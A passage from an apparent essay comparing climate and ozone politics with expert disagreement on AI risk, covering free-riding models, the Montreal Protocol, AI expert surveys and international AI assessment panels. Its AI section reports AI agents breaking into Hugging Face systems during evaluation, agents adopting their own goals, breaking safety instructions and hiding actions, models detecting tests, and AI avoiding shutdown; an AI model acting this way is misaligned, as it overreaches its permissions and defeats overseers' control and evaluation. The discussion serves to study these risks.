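Many scholars would say all these domestic differences are secondary. A country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, add that no world government exists to make countries join in, and that no small group of countries can solve the problem alone. China and the United States together produced only about a third of emissions.

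A simple model shows how strong this incentive is. Let D be the worldwide damage from one tonne of emissions, and s the share of that damage a country suffers itself. Suppose each further tonne is harder to cut than the last, so that the cost of the next tonne is k × a when the country has already cut a tonnes. A self-interested country stops when the next tonne costs it as much as it saves:

k × a = s × D, so a = sD/k.

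The best level of cuts for the world as a whole would be a = D/k. A country that suffers 2% of the damage would therefore make 2% of the cuts the world needs from it.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger disputed the view that free-riding is the main obstacle to climate action. They argued that if it were, countries would match their efforts to those of others and would do nothing without a treaty to hold everyone to account. They found little sign of either. In their view, climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries between those who would gain from it and those who would lose.

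Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free-riding make neither prediction, so the evidence could not count against those models. This objection is serious because, in the formula above, a country's cuts are small but not zero, and they do not depend on what other countries do. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintained that evidence for free-riding was still missing.

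Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but the size of some countries' efforts is a better test of the free-riding view. If a tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage worldwide and Britain suffers 2% of it, a self-interested Britain should be willing to pay only $4 to avoid that tonne. British power stations have paid many times as much. Supporters of the free-riding view could answer that Britain also gained cleaner air and needed less imported fuel. That is true, but it means self-interest justifies far more action than the simple model implies.

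The model also cannot explain the timing of the reversals. Australia's share of climate damage did not change between 2012 and 2014, and neither did Canada's in the spring of 2025. Instead, Australia's governing party changed, and Canada's Liberals changed their view of what they could defend at an election.

Other countries' behaviour affects domestic politics in some ways. Justin Melnick, a political scientist, models governments that learn from one another's policies and finds that this learning can outweigh the temptation to free-ride. The spread of climate laws is consistent with this. Carbon Brief counts 69 countries with framework laws like Britain's, up from four in 2008, and some explicitly copied the British Act. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports experiments in ten large emitting countries, where a foreign government's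 pledge raised support for more ambitious policy only if it came without conditions.

People who oppose a policy for other reasons can also cite free-riding. The US Senate objected in 1997 that developing countries would face no limits, and Badenoch said in 2025 that Britain could not tackle climate change alone. Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, but countries that each produce 1% or less together account for about a third of the total.

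### Democracies and autocracies

Elections ended the Australian carbon price and undid much of American climate policy, but studies do not show that autocracies do better. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They found that democracies made stronger political commitments, such as ratifying treaties and submitting required reports, but that democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous.

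The difference between promises and emissions is unsurprising, because voters and campaigners can reward a government as soon as it signs a treaty, while the cuts impose costs on organised groups for years afterwards. Democracies also tend to be richer, and rich countries emit more per person, so the effect of the political system is hard to separate from that of wealth.

In *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, Hafner-Burton and Mildenberger stress how much democracies differ from one another, and how much autocracies do too. Even if democracies do better on average, fossil fuel interests can capture policy under either system, sometimes to a similar degree. China installed more solar power in 2024 than the rest of the world combined, while also building most of the world's new coal plants. Saudi Arabia, another autocracy, has spent three decades trying to weaken IPCC summaries and slow the UN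 negotiations.

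## Why did countries agree to protect the ozone layer before the science was settled?

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and other products. Scientists suspected that CFCs destroyed the ozone layer but had not yet proved that the chemicals had done any damage. Almost every country later joined the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and CFC production has almost stopped. Governments have achieved much less on climate change, even though they have had much firmer evidence for it.

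### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs are so stable that they do not break down near the ground. They drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which then reacts with ozone:

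Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react again. It can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so the damage continues long after emissions stop, as it does with CO2.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in 1974 that CFCs were carrying chlorine into the ozone layer. They based this on chemistry, because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

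### From spray cans to Montreal

American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half (Cass Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). In 1977 Congress authorised EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, so the agency did not need proof of damage. EPA banned most CFC sprays the following year. The ban cost little because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed.

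Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to 2–4%. American delegates to international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known this in 1977. European governments, which had refused to follow the American ban, saw no reason to change their minds.

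In March 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Formal talks on binding limits began in December 1986. The United States wanted cuts of 95% and the European Community wanted a freeze. In Montreal, negotiators settled on a 50% cut by 1998 and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

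### What scientists still disputed in September 1987

Richard Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told a US Senate committee how little evidence the negotiators had. Benedick had been the chief American negotiator, and he listed several gaps:

- Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live.
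- Models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years if emissions stayed at their existing level.
- The few available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease.
- Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly, which might have had natural causes.

Scientists did broadly agree on a forecast. A large international assessment led by NASA concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFC emissions would cause large losses of ozone.

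Researchers were flying instruments through the Antarctic ozone hole as delegates finished the treaty. About two weeks after the signing, they announced that they had found high levels of reactive chlorine there, which proved that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7–3% since 1969 and by up to 6% in winter.

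Accounts differ on how much the panel settled. Benedick says it implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", but Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says it agreed that ozone was declining but not why. Each is partly right, because the panel blamed the Antarctic hole mainly on man-made chlorine but said only that CFCs might explain some or all of the northern decline. The next major assessment, in 1991, attributed most of the northern decline to chlorine and bromine. Governments therefore signed the treaty a few weeks to six months before scientists settled the cause of the hole, and about four years before they settled the cause of the northern decline.

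### Did experts persuade governments?

Peter Haas doubted that the IPCC was an epistemic community, but he used the ozone case as a leading example of one. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gave governments and companies information and helped write their policies. He thought this affected both when the rules were adopted and how strict they were.

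Experts had access to people in power, but it is hard to measure how much influence they had on their own. A chart of Haas's network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and the NASA scientist Robert Watson, but also Benedick, the chief negotiator, and his superior at the State Department. If Benedick belongs to the network, his support for a strong treaty isn't independent evidence that the network persuaded the government.

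Other parts of President Ronald Reagan's administration opposed strict limits. In 1987, some officials argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and Congress and the press ridiculed them. The Senate voted 80–2 for aggressive action. White House economists then calculated that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, and Reagan personally approved the strong American position. The Senate ratified the treaty unanimously in 1988. Republican voters thus heard a popular Republican president endorse the treaty, but many later heard their leaders dismiss climate change.

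### DuPont and the search for substitutes

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had fought regulation since 1974, but in September 1986 it announced that it would support international limits. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interests had changed. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and prices after inflation had not risen for over a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and would be harder for small competitors to make. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

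DuPont said it was following the science. Its scientists had calculated in 1986 that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and in March 1988 the company announced a complete phase-out within a week of seeing the panel's findings. Scientific evidence and commercial interest probably both mattered. DuPont had opposed limits that would apply only to American companies. Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". A wish to protect market share seems to explain that position better than the company's view of the chemistry does.

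Historians disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or resulted from it. Sunstein says American industry changed its position, apparently because it had made significant progress on safe alternatives. A critic quoted in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) points out that DuPont had identified the leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But according to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company found its early candidates too toxic or too expensive and stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

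The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared American patents that mentioned any of 14 promising substitutes with patents on industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. There were few patents on the substitutes, and their number stayed roughly constant until 1987. She estimated that the treaty then raised the number of these patents by about 400% using one method and 135% using another. They rose gradually over several years, whereas they should have jumped immediately after the signing if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

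This is good evidence that most of the development followed the treaty, though it can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the Antarctic findings, which came two weeks later and made stricter rules likely anyway. Dugoua's results are also compatible with DuPont's early patents, since a company that knows which molecule might work still has to learn how to make it safely and cheaply for millions of refrigerators. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, compared with about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. In 1986 the company had reason to expect it could replace CFCs, but it did not yet have the products.

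### Few producers and a threat to trade

Five chemical companies in the United States, Germany, Britain and France dominated world production of CFCs. Negotiators could therefore change most of the supply by getting these five to comply. The companies could also agree to jointly test the toxicity of new chemicals.

Production could still have moved to countries outside the treaty. To prevent this, members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, and threatened to stop buying products made with them. Suppose a country saves an amount c by staying out, its trade in the affected goods is worth v, and members make up a share n of the market. Staying out pays only if

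c > v × n.

Suppose joining would cost a country $10 million, and trading with the whole market is worth $50 million to it. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, the country gains by staying out until members account for 20% of the market. After that, it gains by joining, and each country that joins increases the members' share, which strengthens the incentive for the rest. This reverses the usual incentive to free-ride. Dugoua cites economists who credit the trade measures with nearly universal membership, though so many countries joined that the threat was rarely tested. Money also helped. Poorer countries had complained that rich ones caused the problem, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay for the poorer countries' transition.

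### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that the American government supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain from it, and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because it expected to lose. The ozone figures below are EPA estimates from the time of the treaty, which Sunstein takes from the economist Scott Barrett. The climate figures draw on a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

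| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same greenhouse gas cuts by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

*Ozone figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and climate figures in billions of 1990 dollars.*

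A self-interested country will act alone if its own cuts bring it more than they cost. For the United States, cutting CFCs alone would have brought an estimated $1,373 billion in benefits, about 65 times the $21 billion cost. The country used so many CFCs that its cuts would have slowed the damage noticeably. EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, by 10.4% if only the United States acted, and by 1.9% under the treaty. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, because other countries' emissions would have brought the loss to 49% by 2100, almost the same as the 50% expected without controls. The treaty was therefore worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans.

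Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the whole Kyoto Protocol on climate change would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein therefore assumed that American cuts alone would bring the country no significant benefit, despite costing $325 billion.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. The benefits EPA estimated come largely from avoiding skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and EPA discounted future benefits only lightly. Sunstein's rough estimate of the treaty's benefits for the whole world up to 2060 is about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of EPA's figure for the United States alone. But the conclusion about ozone still holds, because even if EPA overstated the benefits of the United States acting alone by a factor of 60, they would still have exceeded the costs.

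The climate estimates are more questionable. Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimates ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion without trading. Nordhaus also discounted future harm more heavily than the EPA did for ozone. Most importantly, the estimated benefits were low partly because of the nature of climate change and partly because the Kyoto Protocol was weak, with no limits for developing countries. A stronger agreement would have cost more but also prevented more damage. Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much broader the response has to be.

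Sunstein acknowledges that few senators saw such figures and claims only that a rough sense of them influenced decisions. This explanation fits the United States better than Europe. British people were also at risk of skin cancer, but Britain resisted controls for years, largely to protect its main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. National costs and benefits alone cannot explain this resistance, which also depended on which groups had the government's attention.

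### Did the science have to come first?

Grundmann (2006), in *Ozone and climate*, points out that governments adopted ambitious rules on ozone while the science was uncertain, but only modest ones on climate despite a large consensus. He rejects what he calls the linear model, the common view that scientists reached agreement on ozone and governments then acted on it. From an analysis of media coverage, he concludes that pressure from leading countries and a widespread expectation of action mattered more. On this view, the founders of the IPCC built it on the false assumption that scientific consensus makes governments act.

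The dates support Grundmann on the signing of the treaty, but less well on what followed. A 50% cut in CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept accumulating. Members agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and they tightened the rules again in 1992. By then scientists had proved what caused the Antarctic hole and shown that the original models were too optimistic. Countries had reached a first agreement without this evidence, but it probably helped them strengthen the agreement enough to protect the ozone layer.

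Benedick maintains that scientific consensus was essential even in 1987. He and Grundmann disagree partly because they mean different things by "consensus". There was no agreement that CFCs had begun to do damage, but negotiators had an agreed assessment of what CFCs could do in future, which was enough for governments willing to act on a risk.

Grundmann also describes ozone depletion as a "tame" problem, one with a clear solution, and climate change as a "wicked" one that governments can only manage. But ozone depletion looked less tame before countries agreed to act. Industry warned of enormous costs, and nobody had a proven replacement for the chemicals used in refrigeration and air conditioning. The problem became much easier once companies had a reason to solve it.

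### How climate change differs

Protecting the ozone layer required a few industries to replace one family of chemicals, CFCs. These were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers hardly noticed when the substitutes cost several times as much. By contrast, fossil fuels power most of the world economy, and people see their price every time they fill a car. The companies that lost CFC sales could also win the market for substitutes, while a coal company has no comparable advantage in making solar panels. Maxwell and Briscoe observed that the ozone rules spread costs among many users and concentrated benefits on a few powerful producers, while climate policy does the opposite.

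The treaty has since provided a partial test of these differences. HFC-134a and similar substitutes do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down. The US Senate approved that amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, although no Republican in Congress had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act a month earlier. American manufacturers had lobbied for the amendment because they already had replacements to sell.

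## Do experts agree about AI risk as they do about warming?

AI researchers have no agreed forecast like the scientific one governments could rely on when they limited CFCs in 1987. Most of those who answer surveys accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it, but serious estimates of the probability range from about 0.1% to more than 20%.

### What there would be to agree on

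The consensus on warming is about one claim, that human activity has caused most of it. With AI there are at least five separate questions:

- Could AI cause a catastrophe at all?
- How likely is that?
- How soon could AI systems capable of it exist?
- By what route would it happen? A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, for example, or an AI system might pursue goals of its own and evade attempts to shut it down.
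- What should governments and companies do?

Someone can answer yes to the first question and still consider the chance too small to worry about. Climate scientists would also look divided if a pollster asked them the equivalent questions. They never agreed on what governments should do, and for more than 30 years they could not narrow their estimated range for climate sensitivity. But they agreed on how greenhouse gases warm the planet, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the proposed mechanisms would lead to catastrophe.

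### What AI researchers tell surveys

For several years the standard source on expert opinion was a survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave in autumn 2023. About 15% of those invited replied. Different groups received different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

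| Version of the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause this | 5% | 16% |
| Probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 10% | 19% |
| Probability that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In the second row, the median for extinction caused by losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI in general. It should not be higher at all, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But if researchers held firm views, a small change in wording should not double the median.

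The researchers agreed more about safety research. About 70% wanted it to have a higher priority, though they were divided over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2022 survey, researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly.

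Newer surveys have asked different questions, so they cannot show whether researchers have become more worried. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of these, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental tasks. AI has advanced a lot since then, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

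Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry seek them out.

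Field's result also raises the question of who counts as an expert. The scientists behind the IPCC's attribution statements study the causes of warming for a living. Most AI researchers work on making systems perform better, and few specialise in how those systems might cause a catastrophe. But a survey limited to specialists in AI risk would over-represent people who are worried about it, because people rarely choose that field unless they think the risk is real.

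Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also differ widely, and they change quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The change came largely from AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

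Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel's and Erdil's expectations were roughly a decade apart, though they were not forecasting exactly the same event.

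### Why experts differ

Discussion alone does little to bring the two sides together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work together for about two months. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

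A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose each estimate is the product of three judgments:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2100 × chance that it then has harmful goals × chance that people then fail to stop it.

Someone who puts these three steps at 80%, 50% and 50% gets a total of 20%, while a sceptic who puts them at 40%, 10% and 3% gets 0.12%. These inputs are invented, but they show how moderate differences multiply and why settling one dispute may not help much. If the sceptic accepted the other person's 80% for the first step, the sceptic's total would rise only to 0.24%. Rosenberg's team looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change people's minds, and expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

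The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon harm would come and how severe it would be, rather than whether AI could do great harm.

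Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find exactly where optimists and pessimists about AI differ. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgment or a definition. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with one argument from an optimist and one from a pessimist.

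The models searched these pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. The table compares each premise type's share of root disagreements with the share expected from how often speakers used that type.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
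| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Disagreements over definitions make up the small remainder. Two of the guests, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, illustrate the pattern. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures as problems appear, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential failure.

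Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. Language models did most of the classification, though two human coders checked the arguments extracted for 30 speakers, and the models had to infer many value judgments that speakers left unstated. Still, Rosenberg's team reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If both studies are right, Daniel Sarewitz's warning that scientific disputes often conceal disputes about values applies less to existential risk from AI than one might expect. It may apply more to disputes about how to respond, since two people who agree on a 5% risk can still disagree about how much progress to give up to reduce it.

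Some disagreement would remain even with better forecasts of AI progress. The UN panel cites a recent exercise in which economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters predicted US productivity growth. The median economist expected 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among people assuming the same pace of AI progress.

### Measuring the past and forecasting the future

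Climate scientists can test their explanations of warming against a long record of measured temperatures. AI risk researchers have no comparable record because no AI catastrophe has happened. They have to rely on laboratory tests, small incidents, trends in what AI systems can do, and theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built.

The forecasts behind the ozone treaty are a closer comparison, because they were also about future damage. But the scientists who made them knew the chemical reactions involved and could calculate how quickly chlorine would accumulate. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a future system will have.

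Laboratory tests are also becoming less informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass lowers the expert's estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and would pass 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to 9.5%, so experts who disagreed before the test will still disagree after it.

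Real incidents may do more to lead experts to agree. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

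The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Investigators can establish what happened at Hugging Face, much as climate scientists can establish what caused a warm decade. They still have to judge what those events imply about more capable systems, and LeCun and Yampolskiy could draw opposite conclusions from the same brief.

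Even when experts agree that a risk is low, they may have different reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means having goals their developers did not intend. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

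In a survey about only whether the risk was low, and not why, Anthropic and METR would have counted as agreeing. But if METR's reason is the right one, they may no longer agree once the next, more capable models are released. By contrast, the evidence that humans are warming the planet has become stronger as warming has continued.

### Two assessments inspired by the IPCC

Governments have backed two international assessments of AI. The older one began at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 30 countries, the European Union and the UN asked for a scientific report on AI safety. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC had inspired the report.

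More than 30 people wrote the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts. The countries named include China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also sent reviewers. The writers considered all these comments but had full discretion over the text, which did not need government approval.

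Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They found growing evidence of some harms, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and described others as uncertain but potentially severe. An earlier, interim version of the report in 2024 set out differing opinions on extreme risks, including large-scale unemployment and terrorism, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered a loss of control within several years implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

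The second body is the UN panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join it. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with at most two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve as individuals, and neither the UN nor its member governments approve their findings. The panel cannot consider military uses of AI.

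The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. It concluded that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This claim is much weaker than a forecast of catastrophe, and many sceptics could accept it.

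The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but so far it has documented more consensus than disagreement. The report lists questions the panel cannot yet answer confidently, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It also gives the range of economic forecasts. But it does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe or describe how members' views on that probability differ. According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

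Experts can also agree on wording that others dispute. Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Salvaggio considers the attempt at neutrality political, because governments that adopt the definition may overlook developers' responsibility.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
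|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors? | Elected scientists, mostly from nominees of governments and observer organisations | An independent team writes under an appointed chair; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, they approve the summary line by line | No | No |
| How often does it report? | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Every year, with short briefs in between |
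| How does it express doubt? | Defined scales of likelihood and confidence | Descriptions of competing views | A list of evidence gaps and a general disclaimer |

### Should AI have its own IPCC?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argued that the Safety Report summarises evidence without forming a consensus. IPCC authors meet repeatedly and reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they can describe the alternative interpretations. Bommasani, who wrote before the UN panel existed, wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to try something similar. Its 2024 meeting drew over 16,000 people, far more than any panel could include.

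NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the outcome. Bommasani acknowledged this and thought conflict-of-interest rules could deal with it. A bigger difficulty is that Bommasani hoped for consensus on policy, which the IPCC does not attempt.

Another argument for copying the IPCC is that governments seldom dispute findings they have approved. No government has committed itself in this way to the findings of the UN's AI panel, which the United States opposed from the start. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that countries voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. A right to approve the panel's text would probably not have changed the American vote,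 since the same administration had ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC a month earlier.

Government approval would also cause problems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that IPCC approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. If governments had to approve the AI panel's reports, the United States and China could each weaken sentences about their own companies. A panel that is independent of governments may still not be independent of industry, and four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

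The clearest reason not to copy the IPCC exactly is that AI changes much faster than the climate. The UN's AI panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the length would double about ten times during a six-year assessment, an increase of more than a thousandfold. An IPCC report can stay useful for years because the physics does not change and the temperature moves by only a few tenths of a degree. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that long cycles leave time for thorough review, and that the AI panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

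The IPCC also works mainly from published research, whereas AI companies hold much of the evidence about their most advanced models. The UN panel found that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessment based only on published papers would have missed those examples.

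Some of the IPCC's methods do not depend on its slow schedule or on government approval. A panel that reports annually could define its terms for likelihood, publish its replies to reviewers, and ask members to write down their own estimates before discussing them, as the IPCC's guidance suggests. If it published the spread of those estimates, governments would learn more than they would from a sentence vague enough for all 40 members to accept. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain's representative urged its members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to make those procedures public.

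## Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

So far, AI divides American voters by party much less than climate change does. Most Republicans and most Democrats want more regulation of AI and want the government to keep it under human control. But since 2024 they have increasingly disagreed about whom to trust with it, and by autumn 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

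### Concern, rules and trust

Polls about AI measure three things that are easy to confuse: how worried people are, whether they want rules, and whom they trust to write them. A Democrat may want strict rules and still expect a Republican administration to write bad ones.

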